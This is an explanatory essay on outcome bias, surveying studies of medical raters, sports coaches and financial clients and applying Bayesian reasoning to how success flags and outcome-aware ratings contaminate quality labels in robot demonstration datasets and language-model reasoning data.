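The same doubt applies to the importance of investigating. Lea and colleagues argue that the opportunity to learn was the same in every version, since chance alone determined the harm. A hospital might still have good reasons to investigate a death first, including what it owes the patient's family. But the outcome then determines which decisions get examined as well as how harshly. Plaum and colleagues make this point about emergency care, where hospitals that investigate only the cases that ended badly will miss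 poor care that ended well.

### Basketball coaches after a narrow loss

In all of these medical studies, raters judged written cases and had nothing to gain or lose. Professional basketball coaches in the NBA choose five players to start each game, and their jobs depend on the results. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, treated a change in the starting line-up as a sign that the coach was revising his strategy.

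They focused on games that a team had narrowly won or lost, and Price explains why in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. Teams that lose by one point and teams that win by one point win almost the same share of the five games before and the five games after. A coach therefore learns almost nothing more about a team from a one-point loss than from a one-point win, and should respond to the two in about the same way.

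Across more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. BYU, the economists' university, reported in its press release *moral victories might spare you losing again* that coaches changed the line-up after a third of narrow losses and a quarter of narrow wins. That is a larger increase, of about a third, so the two accounts may define a narrow game differently. According to the abstract of the 2015 paper, coaches changed more after a loss even when the loss was expected.

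The economists also looked at the opponents' free-throw percentage, which is almost pure luck for the coach. A free throw is an unopposed shot that a player takes after a foul, and a team takes about 25 in a game and makes about 75%. A coach can influence how many free throws the opponents get, but he has very little control over how many go in. When the opponents made 80% instead of 70%, a difference of about 2.5 points, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters for the next game. The effect is small, but it should be zero. The betting market's point spread, a forecast of the winning margin, had almost no correlation with free-throw luck, so there is little sign that the luck was predictable.

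Hidden information is hardly a concern here, because the coach is judging his own decision. He also learns things about his players from watching the game that the score doesn't show, but he does so in narrow wins as well as narrow losses.

A coach who changes his line-up may not think less of the old one. NBA teams fire coaches in the middle of almost every season, usually for losing, so a coach might still believe in his line-up but change it to show the owner and the fans that he is responding. In that case, the bias is partly theirs. Whatever the motive, the changes seem to be mistakes in basketball terms, since BYU says they lead to extra losses.

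In *Replication: Do Coaches Stick With What Barely Worked?*, Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023) replicated the pattern in the NBA and also found it in the top women's professional basketball league, college basketball and the National Football League. They also found that the bias had weakened over time, though the published version limits this finding to "some instances". Lefgren and colleagues had already reported the bias among professional football coaches in a 2011 working paper.

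### Paying financial agents for luck

In laboratory experiments on financial agents, raters have money at stake and complete information about the decision. In one experiment in Tilburg, 67 students acted as clients and 67 as agents. The agent divided the client's 100 points between a safe asset, which kept its value, and a risky one. The risky asset had a one-third chance of a 250% profit and otherwise lost everything, for an average gain of about 17%. The client knew these odds and saw how much the agent had invested. The client could then pay the agent a reward of up to 100 points out of a separate sum. Each pair played five rounds.

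Clients who set the reward before learning the result gave an average of 18.7 points when the investment later succeeded and 18.9 when it later failed. Clients who already knew the result gave an average of 28.8 points after a success and 10.5 after a failure. Knowing the result therefore raised the reward by about ten points after a success and lowered it by about eight after a failure.

These clients had a reason to reward good decisions, because the same agent would invest for them again in the next round. Instead, they rewarded the result of a random draw. But a client who has just made a profit may use the reward to share it, without thinking any better of the decision.

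Two further experiments ruled out that explanation. In the first, 297 online participants imagined that an adviser had put either $1,500 or $8,500 of their $10,000 into the same risky asset. They rated their satisfaction with the decision and with its outcome separately, so they could be pleased with the profit and still disapprove of the risk. The outcome still affected their satisfaction with the decision, and a success raised it more than a failure lowered it.

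In the second, students in Heidelberg first told their agent how cautiously or aggressively to invest. Afterwards they sent the agent one of four messages, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied" with the investment decision. Although the students had set the standard for a good decision in advance, they gave agents who departed from their request and won a higher average rating (1.1, where 0 is neutral) than agents who followed it and lost (0.6).

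### Do expertise, seniority or incentives shrink the bias?

Expertise doesn't remove the bias. The gap between the Rotterdam supervisors' average scores was about 11% of the length of their scale. The corresponding figures for laypeople judging medical decisions were about 12% in Baron and Hershey's first experiment and 18% in Aiyer and colleagues' replication. The cases and designs differ too much for a proper comparison between experts and laypeople, but I see no sign in these figures that the effect was much smaller among the supervisors.

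Lea and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because experts, healthcare staff and the public all judged the same incidents. They conclude that expertise in patient safety reduces outcome bias without eliminating it. Averaged over all three outcomes, responsibility ratings were 2.82 for experts with a clinical background, 2.66 for other experts, 3.39 for healthcare staff and 3.67 for the public. These averages show that experts blame the staff involved less in general, but not that their ratings change less between no harm and death, as they would if experts had less outcome bias.

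Punitive recommendations rose with the severity of harm by similar amounts among experts, the public and healthcare staff. The share of experts who chose at least one punitive recommendation rose from 14.6% after little or no harm to 24.4% after a death. Among the public it rose from 25% to 34%, and among healthcare staff from 12.7% to 25.4%. The experts' increase amounts to four people, from 6 to 10 out of 41, so a real difference between the groups could easily have gone undetected.

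The better argument that expertise protects against outcome bias comes from Plaum and colleagues' headache case. Physicians who knew that the complication was rare did not raise their estimate of its probability or rate the care lower after reading that it had happened. Outcomes may influence experts less when they know a field well enough to be sure of the odds and the right treatment. That is a plausible reading of one null result, but no laypeople rated the same case, and the outcome strongly affected the same physicians in the other three cases. An engineer who hires experienced operators to score demonstrations therefore can't count on their experience to keep luck from affecting the scores, especially when the choice was difficult.

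Plaum and colleagues report that years of clinical experience made no difference, and that the earlier American study found the same. As they describe it, their analysis tested whether experienced physicians gave higher or lower ratings overall, not whether outcomes affected them less, and the same distinction applies to Lea and colleagues' experts. Two thirds of their physicians also had at least ten years of experience and only 16 had three years or less, so the sample was poorly suited to finding a difference. However, they cite a 1991 study in which residents showed more framing bias than experienced physicians. Framing bias is a different error, in which the way someone presents a problem changes the answer, so the study only indirectly supports the idea that seniority helps.

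Incentives don't remove the bias either. It appears among coaches whose jobs are at stake and among clients who were paying with their own experimental earnings, though the sums in Tilburg were small, at one euro cent per point. Incentives might still reduce the bias, but none of these studies compared the same raters or the same task with high and low stakes. Meier and colleagues found that the bias weakened over time. Competition may be slowly correcting coaches, but the trend could have many other causes.

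The effect of an incentive also depends on what it rewards. The Tilburg clients stood to gain from encouraging good investments, but they still paid for lucky outcomes. A coach who fears for his job may gain more from visibly reacting to a loss than from keeping a line-up he thinks is right, so higher stakes could make him respond more to the outcome.

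## When is an outcome fair evidence about a decision?

An outcome is fair evidence when the rater doesn't already know everything the decision-maker knew or did. The 2011 version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* gives the example of a home buyer who finds a massive mold problem shortly after the sale. He may reasonably suspect that the seller knew more than she disclosed.

Baron and Hershey make the same point about an experiment by Mitchell and Kalb (1981), in which nurses judged a colleague who had, for example, left a bed railing down. When the patient fell out of bed, the raters thought a fall had been more likely. That could be hindsight bias, but a nurse on the ward might have known whether the patient was alert or slept fitfully, and the raters didn't. A fall is some evidence that the patient was restless, which would make leaving the railing down a worse decision.

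Judging by outcomes is most useful when the rater has little other information, especially when decision-makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew. For example, a physician can misreport the risk he saw more easily than he can hide a death. But a rater can't learn a patient's preferences from the outcome, such as how much the man in the bypass case minded the pain or feared the operation.

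In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) used this argument to criticize other researchers' studies, which showed people judging by outcomes but didn't establish that doing so was a bias.

### How far should one outcome move a rating?

Suppose that good decisions succeed 80% of the time and poor ones 40%, that both are equally common, and that the rater sees only the outcome. Out of 100 decisions, the results would on average be:

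| | Succeed | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good decisions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Poor decisions | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| All decisions | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Good decisions account for 40 of the 60 successes, so a success raises the chance that the decision was good from a half to two thirds. Good decisions account for only 10 of the 40 failures, so a failure lowers that chance to a quarter.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

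odds of a good decision after the outcome = odds before × (probability of the outcome if the decision was good ÷ probability if it was poor)

The ratio in brackets is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 for a success, which turns even odds into 2 to 1. For a failure it is 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3, which turns them into 1 to 3. A failure moves the odds further than a success here, so a rater who reacts more strongly to failures isn't necessarily biased.

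The starting odds also matter. If 90% of an experienced operator's decisions are good, the odds that a given decision was good start at 9 to 1 and fall to 3 to 1 after a failure. The decision was still probably good, and a rater who marks it as poor has overreacted to real evidence.

Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that Hershey and Baron's criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. An example of affirming the consequent is arguing that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and therefore it rained. The version for decisions is presumably that good decisions usually turn out well, this one turned out well, and so it was probably good.

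In the worked example, if only 10% of decisions are good, a success raises the chance that the decision was good to just 18%, so the objection is right that a successful decision isn't necessarily "probably good". But a success still makes a good decision more likely whenever good decisions succeed more often than poor ones, and the defence of judging by outcomes needs only this weaker claim.

Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge decisions by their outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias. That is reasonable for psychology, but an engineer who wants to use the ratings to measure decision quality has to settle it, because fair inference from outcomes improves the ratings and bias makes them worse.

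### Why the update disappears in the laboratory

In the bypass case, a rater may be unsure whether operating was wise, but the patient's chance of surviving the operation is 92% either way. The ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 0.92 ÷ 0.92 = 1 after a success and 0.08 ÷ 0.08 = 1 after a death, so neither outcome changes the rater's odds that the decision was good. This holds whenever the rater knows the choice and its chance of success, because the outcome then has the same probability however good the decision was.

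Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, created this situation with real money. One student, the principal, started with one winning number and won $6 if a die landed on any of her numbers. Another student, the agent, could buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. The principal saw how many he had bought and could then pay 25 cents for each dollar she took from his earnings, up to $4. She already knew the agent's effort exactly, so she could learn nothing about it from the die roll.

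Principals who saw the roll first took an average of about $1.50 from the agent after a loss and $0.50 after a win, and a gap appeared at every level of effort. Bad luck increased the punishment as much as a 1.4-standard-deviation drop in effort did. The punishments of principals who had to decide before they saw the roll were twice as responsive to effort. Uninvolved people recruited online, who paid their own money to punish agents, were as biased as the principals.

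Brownback and Kuhn also tested whether a mistaken inference lay behind the punishments. They showed online participants an agent's effort and luck in one round, and paid them to guess his average effort across all 13 rounds. Bad luck lowered the guesses as much as a 0.25 standard deviation drop in effort. These participants had no reason to be disappointed by his luck, yet they treated it as a clue to his character.

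Brownback and Kuhn suggest that people may count the outcome as separate evidence even though they have seen the effort directly, which makes the outcome redundant. The effect sizes suggest that this explains only a small part of the bias. If people punished agents only for what they believed about them, bad luck should have been equivalent to the same drop in effort in both tasks, but the equivalent drop was more than five times larger for punishment. Brownback (2025, *Outcome bias*) has registered a follow-up that varies how the chance events are presented and measures whether outcomes also affect people's views of an agent in other areas.

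### How much of an outcome is luck?

We can use the same numbers to calculate how much of the variation in outcomes comes from decision quality. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, good decisions average 0.8 and poor ones 0.4, so the overall average is 0.6.

- Quality variance: both kinds of decision lie 0.2 from the overall average, which gives 0.2² = 0.04.
- Luck variance: a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). This is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for good decisions and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for poor ones, or 0.20 on average.
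- Signal: quality variance divided by total variance is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.20), which is one sixth, or about 17%.

A fair rater should move their estimate by the same fraction, one sixth. Before seeing the outcome, the rater would give a decision like this a 60% chance of success. A success should move that estimate a sixth of the way to 100%, to about 67%, and a failure should move it a sixth of the way to zero, to 50%. These figures match the earlier ones, since a two-thirds chance of a good decision and a one-third chance of a poor one also give a 67% chance of success. Someone who treats a success flag as a quality score moves the estimate all the way to 100% or zero, six times too far.

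If n outcomes come from decisions of the same quality, and luck in one doesn't affect the others, averaging them divides the variance due to luck by n. Decision quality then accounts for 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.20/n) of the variance in the average. For ten outcomes this is 0.04 ÷ 0.06, or about 67%.

| Outcomes averaged | Signal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 45 | 90% |

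Bayes' rule shows the same improvement. Eight successes out of ten raise the chance that the decisions were good from 50% to 97%, while five out of ten lower it to 12%. Six out of ten lower it only to 44%, so even ten outcomes can leave a rater undecided.

Both conditions can fail. If an operator learns between attempts, the ten outcomes don't all reflect the same level of quality. Luck can also carry over from one outcome to the next. The Conversation's *Skill vs luck* describes a study of young researchers in the Netherlands. Those who narrowly won a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who narrowly missed it. The winners hadn't published more in the following years, but they secured much more funding, perhaps partly because later reviewers took the early award as a sign of ability. A run of successes like this may provide little more evidence than the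 first one.

### Outcomes of demonstrations

The 80% and 40% are only an illustration. In real demonstrations, the signal in a success flag depends on how much skill affects the outcome. Suppose careful operators plug in a cable 99% of the time and careless ones 10%. A single outcome is then about 80% signal, and one failure lowers the chance that the operator was careful from 50% to about 1%. Now suppose that care raises the success rate for pulling a part from a tangled bin only from 48% to 52%. One outcome is then less than 0.2% signal, and the average of 624 outcomes is 50% signal.

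A rater may also lack information that the operator had. Some remote-control systems pass contact forces back to the operator's hand, and a video doesn't show them. Two recordings of an operator pushing a plug into a socket might look the same on camera, but in one the operator feels the plug catch on the rim and eases off, while in the other the operator keeps pushing and a pin bends. The bent pin is fair evidence that the second operator ignored something they could feel, so a rater is right to score that recording lower. If the operators had no force feedback and worked from the same images as the rater, the outcome would be much weaker evidence of what they knew.

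An outcome could be evidence of how a robot operator moved. In a pilot version of Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment, students gave the physician's surgical skill as a reason for counting the outcome. The same reason is a good one for robot operators, who both make the choice and carry it out, as long as the score is meant to cover execution as well as judgment.

A rater can also miss something visible on the recording, such as a grip slightly off center, so a failure is a good reason to watch again. The second viewing justifies a lower score only if the rater finds a fault, and a fair rater would check the successes just as closely.

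Averaging helps less when the aim is to score individual recordings. The average of ten attempts by one operator shows how good that operator usually is, but not which attempts were careless. An engineer can use such averages to compare operators or strategies, but a single recording's success flag is still only 17% signal in the original example.

### Telling fair inference from bias

Baron and Hershey's method of giving raters every relevant fact can be adapted to recordings. In the plug example, some raters would see only the video, and others would also see a record of the forces. Within each group, half would see a successful attempt and half a matching failed one, with the operator's actions and the forces as similar as possible up to the moment when chance decided the result. If raters were only inferring what the operator felt, the gap in ratings between successes and failures should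 disappear in the group with the force record.

Brownback and Kuhn in effect ran the second half of this test, and the gap remained. Fisher et al. found in a bankruptcy prediction task that outcomes affected performance ratings less when evaluators could observe the decision process. We would expect this if evaluators were drawing fair inferences from outcomes, but seeing the process could also reduce bias by giving them something better to judge.

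When nobody can supply the missing information, the gap between ratings after success and after failure is a rougher check. With the original numbers, a rater who scores a decision by its percentage chance of being good should give 67 after a success and 25 after a failure, a gap of 42 points. Fair inference would not produce a much wider gap. But this check needs an estimate of how often good and poor decisions succeed, which an engineer may not have.

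Researchers can also look at outcomes that chance decided. The 2011 version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* models a football coach who uses the final margin to judge whether he has the right game plan. A win is a margin above zero, so once he knows the margin, the win adds no evidence. A biased coach counts the win as further evidence, so his chance of changing plans jumps at a margin of zero.

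In 5,661 professional football games, a team's balance of passing and running was more than twice as persistent after a win as after a loss. Fair inference could explain that difference, since a win is evidence that the plan was good. It can't easily explain why the difference remained after very close games, or why coaches changed their offense after the defense had failed. Coaches also responded as much to expected results as to surprising ones, although they should have learned nothing new from a result they expected.

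*Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) applies the same idea to soccer shots that hit the goalpost or crossbar. According to The Conversation, 2,387 of these shots went in and 10,679 bounced away. Gauriot and Page matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimeters of the same spot and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. Yet journalists gave the scorers much higher match ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next game.

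UTS (2019), the Sydney university where Page worked, reported that a lucky goal raised the ratings of up-and-coming players more than those of established ones. Raters who know little about a player should learn more from good evidence about that player. But the lucky bounce was hardly evidence, so the journalists and coaches may have used a sensible rule where it didn't apply.

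## How do outcomes get into the labels on demonstrations?

Outcomes get into the labels in three main ways. Raters may see the outcome when they score a recording, and may have instructions to count it. Engineers may discard failed attempts, so nobody rates them, or may use a success flag as the training signal, with no separate judgment of quality. Robot-learning projects from 2025 and 2026 document all three, but none measured how much of a label comes from luck.

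### Raters who see the outcome

Eval-Actions, a collection by Liu and colleagues, holds more than 13,000 recorded robot attempts at over 150 tasks, such as stacking bowls or tidying a medicine box. People steered the robots in some attempts, and learned policies controlled them in the others. Ten experts scored every attempt in an annotated subset. They received the video, a description of the task and the outcome, and each gave a single whole number from 1 to 10, where 1 to 3 means low quality, 4 to 7 moderate and 8 to 10 high. The label is the average of the ten scores.

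The experts scored on four criteria: success, smooth motion, few visible collisions or drops, and speed. Their scores therefore depended partly on the outcome, though they did not use the identity of the policy. Counting success is sensible here because Liu and colleagues built the collection to evaluate robot policies, and people who want a robot to stack bowls care whether it succeeds.

The error occurs when an engineer treats the same score as a measure of decision quality and uses it to weight demonstrations. A careful attempt that failed because a bowl happened to slip would count for less than an identical attempt without the slip. If the engineer also filters on the success flag, the outcome counts twice.

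The score reflects more than success. Liu and colleagues trained a model, AutoEval, to predict the experts' scores, and used it to rate 100 runs by each of five policies. The policy RDT succeeded more often than the policy ACT (56% of runs against 40%) but had a lower average score (2.43 against 3.70).

Failed attempts can still get ratings near the bottom of the scale. The project's web page, *Trustworthy Evaluation of Robotic Manipulation*, shows three sample ratings by AutoEval. A failed run that left a bowl untouched got 2.0, a smooth run that stacked both bowls got 5.0, and a flawless run got 9.0. The reasons for the 2.0 include both the failure and hesitant, uneven motion, so we can't tell from this sample what a smooth failure would get.

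A second kind of label in Eval-Actions shows more exactly how an outcome can change a score for motion. Experts ranked small batches of videos from best to worst, and Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to reproduce those rankings:

S = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ′ ÷ Σᵢ wᵢ

Each sᵢ is a measurement of the movement, such as its smoothness, and wᵢ is its weight. If the attempt broke no condition on success or safety, sᵢ′ equals sᵢ. Otherwise, sᵢ′ is sᵢ divided by a penalty λ. For example, an attempt that measures 8 for smoothness and 6 for speed, with equal weights, scores 7. If an attempt with the same smoothness and speed fails and the penalty is 2, the two measurements become 4 and 3, and the score falls to 3.5.

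A genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of settings and keeps varying the best ones, searched for the weights and penalties that brought the formula's ranking closest to the experts'. If the experts ranked a movement lower because it ended badly, the fitted penalty would reflect that, and the formula would apply it to every later recording with no expert involved. Liu and colleagues rightly describe the resulting labels as diagnostic and not as physical ground truth.

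### Why agreement between raters doesn't help

The ten experts agreed closely. Liu and colleagues compared each expert's scores with those of the other experts and found an average rank correlation of 0.91. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the recordings rather than between the experts, was 0.88 for one expert's scores and 0.99 for the average of all ten.

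These figures are impressive, but they don't measure outcome bias, because all ten experts saw the same outcome for each recording. If they all took off a point because a bowl slipped, they would agree perfectly, and the reliability measure would treat the lost point as a real difference between recordings. Averaging over ten raters reduces the effect of their individual quirks but not of any bias they share. Averaging over ten attempts by the same operator, by contrast, does reduce the share of luck in the score.

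Written reasons are no better as a safeguard. AutoEval can produce an explanation along with its score, for example that the robot dropped a towel during a handover. But *BOT-Scale* (2026), which proposes a rival scoring method, objects that these explanations are computed separately from the score, so nobody can recompute the score from the evidence they cite. *BOT-Scale* instead uses its records of the robot's behavior as the terms of the score. The Rotterdam supervisors likewise commented almost entirely on the trainee's reasoning, although the patient's outcome had changed their grades.

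A model that learns from expert scores will also tend to learn any influence the outcome had on those scores. Training on Eval-Actions raised the correlation between the experts' scores and those of InternVL3.5-4B, a general-purpose vision-language model, from 0.01 to 0.80, so nearly all of its ability to judge robots came from the experts' labels. AutoEval is also trained to predict the score and the success flag together in one line of text, which is convenient for evaluating policies but does nothing to keep the score independent of the flag.

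### Attempts that nobody rates

Leaving out failed attempts keeps raters from being biased against them, but it also means the labels cover only successes. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran three policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, using four tasks and two types of robot. Three experts then graded how well the robot had carried out the task, but only in the 908 successful runs.

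Valle and colleagues wanted to show that success alone isn't enough to judge a run, and the recordings support them. Some robots collided with objects, took unstable or roundabout paths, or dropped things repeatedly before finishing, and Valle and colleagues note that some successes seemed to come from chance. The automatic check for success uses only the final state, such as whether an object has reached its target position, so it passes lucky runs as well as skillful ones. The experts could still give a lucky run a low grade.

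The experts had no chance to do the reverse for an unlucky run, because they saw only successful ones. In the earlier example, good decisions succeed 80% of the time and poor ones 40%. Of 100 attempts, half of them good, 60 succeed and go to the experts. If the experts judge perfectly, they keep the 40 good ones and throw out the 20 poor ones. The 10 good attempts that failed never reach them, so they can't be restored however careful the grading is.

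Such a filter also discards more careful attempts at hard tasks than at easy ones. If careful operators succeed at plugging in a cable 99% of the time, the filter discards 1% of their attempts. If they succeed at pulling a part from a tangled bin only 52% of the time, it discards 48%. An engineer who collects equal numbers of careful attempts at both tasks would end up with nearly twice as many recordings of the cable task.

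One advantage of grading only successes is that a difference in grades between two of the 908 runs can't come from one having succeeded and the other having failed. Knowing that a run succeeded may have raised all the grades a little, but it wouldn't have changed their order much unless it raised some more than others. These labels may be cleaner for ranking successful recordings by quality than scores from a set that also includes failures.

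Grades given only to successful attempts are less suitable for comparing policies. Suppose one policy succeeds only when the object is in an easy position, and another also succeeds in some hard positions, but clumsily. The second policy may have the lower average grade because nobody graded the first policy's failures in the hard positions.

Valle and colleagues' automatic measures could partly fill the gap, because an engineer can compute them for any run. One is the average size of the change between successive movement commands, which tends to be large when a robot hesitates between actions. Several of the measures agreed moderately or strongly with the experts' grades. Some also separated graded successes from failed runs, which is useful for detecting failure when there is no automatic check but doesn't show which failed runs were good attempts with bad luck.

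Large training collections often contain no failures for anyone to grade. Liu and colleagues compare Eval-Actions with six of them:

| Collection | Year | Recordings | Failed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 2023 | 60,000 | None listed |
| Dobb-E | 2023 | 5,600 | None listed |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2024 | More than 1 million | None listed |
| RH20T | 2024 | 13,000 | None listed |
| DROID | 2024 | 76,000 | None listed |
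| RoboMIND | 2025 | 107,000 | 1,600 |
| Eval-Actions | 2026 | 13,000 | 2,800 |

About 1.5% of RoboMIND's recordings (1,600) include failures, but in most of these the robot lost its grip and tried again rather than failing outright. Liu and colleagues deliberately included failures in Eval-Actions, where they make up about a fifth of the recordings.

The comparison comes from people presenting a new collection that includes failures, and it doesn't establish why the other collections list none. Operators may have deleted bad attempts and recorded the task again. The tasks may have been easy enough that few attempts failed. Or the publishers may have released only the attempts they thought useful for training, which is what most of these collections are for.

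How much luck the selection lets in depends on how often operators failed. If they hardly ever failed, the filter removed almost nothing. If they deleted a third of their attempts, the collection has been strongly filtered by outcome, but later users receive it as if it were unfiltered. An engineer can't tell from the remaining recordings which case applies. Calculating how strongly a success indicates quality requires the success rate, which can't be known without counting the deleted attempts.

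### From a success mark to a training signal

The most elaborate procedure is RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), which Amin and colleagues used to train π\*0.6, a policy that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles cardboard boxes. RL is reinforcement learning, or training on rewards. RECAP converts one mark per attempt into a "positive" or "negative" tag on the individual actions, and the policy learns from all of the attempts, including the failed ones.

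A person first labels each robot attempt as a success or a failure. Amin and colleagues define success separately for each task. Making a double espresso counts as a success if the robot completes every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. The ordinary T-shirt task requires a folded shirt on a stack in one corner of the table. A stricter version, which they used to remove one particular fault, also requires the collar to face up. The same fold could therefore be labeled a success in one experiment and a failure in the other.

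One study measured success rates by having raters judge each attempt on several aspects of quality and combining these judgments into one success label. Opinions about process can therefore affect outcome labels, just as outcomes can affect judgments of process.

Amin and colleagues then turn the mark into rewards. Every step of an attempt except the last gets a reward of −1. The last step gets 0 after a success and −C_fail, a large penalty, after a failure. The return at any moment is the sum of the rewards from then to the end. It is −1,000 at a moment 1,000 steps before a success, and −1,000 − C_fail at a moment 1,000 steps before a failure. The returns for each task are then rescaled to lie between −1 and 0.

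A second model, the value function, learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction. Its prediction is roughly an estimate of how long the task will still take, with a large penalty if failure looks likely. Training moves the prediction for each moment towards the return that followed it, even for moments in a failed attempt before anything went wrong. If many attempts pass through similar moments and most succeed, the prediction settles near their average return, so a single unlucky failure has little influence.

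The predictions then give each action an advantage, which measures whether things went better or worse than expected over the next N steps:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + predicted return after them − predicted return before them

In this invented example, which leaves out the rescaling, a robot has a predicted return of −1,000 at one moment, and a window of 50 steps carries a 50-point penalty.

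| What happens in the next 50 steps | Predicted return afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The robot locks the coffee holder in place at the first try | −900 | −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50 |
| The robot hesitates | −980 | −50 − 980 + 1,000 = −30 |
| The robot drops the holder | −1,600 | −50 − 1,600 + 1,000 = −650 |

An action whose advantage is above a threshold gets the text tag "Advantage: positive", and any other action gets "Advantage: negative". In pre-training, Amin and colleagues set each task's threshold at the 30th percentile of the value function's predictions for that task. The policy receives the tag along with the images and the instruction, and learns which actions go with which tag. When the robot is in use, the engineers give the policy the positive tag.

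Luck affects RECAP's tags much less than it would affect a success flag on the whole recording. Suppose a robot does everything well for three minutes and then a cup tips over at the end. A weight based on the flag would be lower for all three minutes. In RECAP, the tag on an early action depends on what happened in the next N steps and on how promising the situation looked after them. The cup tips over long after those steps, so the accident can affect the early tags only through the value function, which also learns from many other attempts.

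Luck inside the window still fully affects the tag. If the holder slips because its handle happened to be wet, the drop lowers the predicted return and the action gets a negative tag, just as it would after a careless grip. Amin and colleagues recognize that real-world rewards may be ambiguous or partly random, but they don't report how often a tag was due to chance.

The averaging is also only as good as the data behind it. Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts at the T-shirt task in each round of improvement, and for box assembly 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human help. Two attempts never look exactly alike on camera, so a large network could memorize a particular failed attempt instead of learning what usually happens in similar situations. To limit this overfitting, they mixed a small amount of web data into the training of the value function. Earlier training on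 a much larger set of demonstrations should help too.

### Corrections that are positive by default

In RECAP, an expert watches some of the attempts and can take over the controls to prevent or repair a mistake. Every action in these corrections gets a positive tag, whatever its computed advantage. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions".

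Amin and colleagues don't fully believe the assumption. They write elsewhere that intervening disrupts the attempt, that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections are mainly good for fixing large mistakes. When the policy first learns a specific task, they also count every demonstration as positive, which they found gave slightly better results.

These tags depend on who acted. They contain no outcome bias, since a correction stays positive even if it fails to save the attempt, but nobody judges the correction's quality either, so an operator's panicked grab gets the same tag as a skillful recovery. These corrections are the only actions in RECAP guaranteed a positive tag. For a team with good operators, this may still work better than computing the tag from a noisy outcome.

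A correction can also make the robot's own actions look better than they were. If the robot is about to crush a box, the operator steps in, and the attempt is marked a success, the value function learns that the moment before the correction led to success. It may then rate the robot's actions up to that moment too highly, because the result includes the operator's skill. Amin and colleagues can add the whole attempt to the training data, including the part before the correction, so this could happen, though they don't report a test of it.

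### Right answers and faulty reasoning

Developers of language models face the same problem with written reasoning. When a model solves a math problem in several steps, a computer can check the final answer far more easily than a person can check each step, so developers often label the steps by the answer. In the simplest version, every step is labeled correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if the answer is wrong.

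This version has the same flaw as a success flag on a whole robot recording. If a solution has nine sound steps and a mistake in the tenth, all ten get the label "incorrect". A finer version starts from one step, has a model finish the solution several times, and labels the step with the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If eight of ten attempts starting after the ninth step succeed, that step gets 0.8, and the mistake in the original tenth step doesn't lower its label. This is close to what RECAP's value function estimates, which is how well things usually go from a given point.

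Repeated continuations remove luck that comes after a step, but not luck in the step itself. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid and gives the wrong result for nearly every other fraction (26/63 would become 2/3). Every continuation from 1/4 starts with the right value, so the step would get a label near 1, and running more continuations would make that label more precise without correcting it.

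The mistake would show up only on other problems, because crossing out digits fails on most of them. But each step in a training set gets its label from its own problem, and whether the bad rule's failures outnumber its lucky successes depends on which problems the developer chose.

A model that judges the reasoning directly can still let outcomes into the labels if it misses faults in work that ended well, even though it can read the steps. Liu and colleagues give two examples from robotics. In one, two robot arms folded a towel and hung it on a rack but dropped it while passing it from one arm to the other. The model QwenVL3-4B described the handover as seamless and gave the run 8 out of 10, while AutoEval detected the drop and gave it 5. In the other, InternVL3.5-4B gave 9 to a successful bowl-stacking run that included a repeated, unnecessary movement, and AutoEval again gave 5.

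Liu and colleagues chose these examples to show AutoEval at its best, and two examples can't establish a rate. They also don't show that success caused the oversight. The judges may have been poor at seeing small events in video, and might have missed a drop in a failed run too. To separate the explanations, someone would have to show the same judge the same flawed steps with a right answer in one version and a wrong answer in the other.

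Nakayashiki's experiment gives some reason to expect outcomes to matter, since one unlucky failure sometimes steered models away from the better tool. A judge of written solutions can also easily compare the final answer with a known one, and may check a plausible-looking argument less carefully when the answers match. I expect this effect to be largest where the steps are hard to check, which is also where developers most want a judge's help.

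### Has anyone randomized the outcome for annotators?

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the outcome shown to people who label training data and then compared their labels. The closest evidence comes from people who grade work professionally, such as the Rotterdam supervisors. The claim that outcome bias affects quality scores on demonstrations is therefore an inference from that evidence.

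The inference has good support, because the bias has appeared in very different raters and kinds of decision, and the supervisors used the same kind of scale as the Eval-Actions experts. The one-point gap in the supervisors' ratings would be enough to move a recording from 8 to 7, and so from high quality to moderate.

But some differences could make the effect smaller in robot labeling. An expert who scores a robot can watch the whole movement, whereas someone who reads about a surgeon gets a few lines of text. Good evidence about the process may reduce the outcome's influence, as it seemed to in the bankruptcy task that Fisher et al. studied. Robot annotators also score many attempts at the same task, so they may develop a firm standard for what a good grip looks like. That protection has limits, because the students in the first bypass experiment saw both outcomes of each decision and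 still rated the successes higher.

Outcome bias is harder to identify in Eval-Actions because the experts were supposed to count success. The rubric calls for a lower score when an attempt fails, so bias would appear only if experts deducted too much for the failure or rated the motion as less smooth than it was. A single overall score isn't enough to detect either one.

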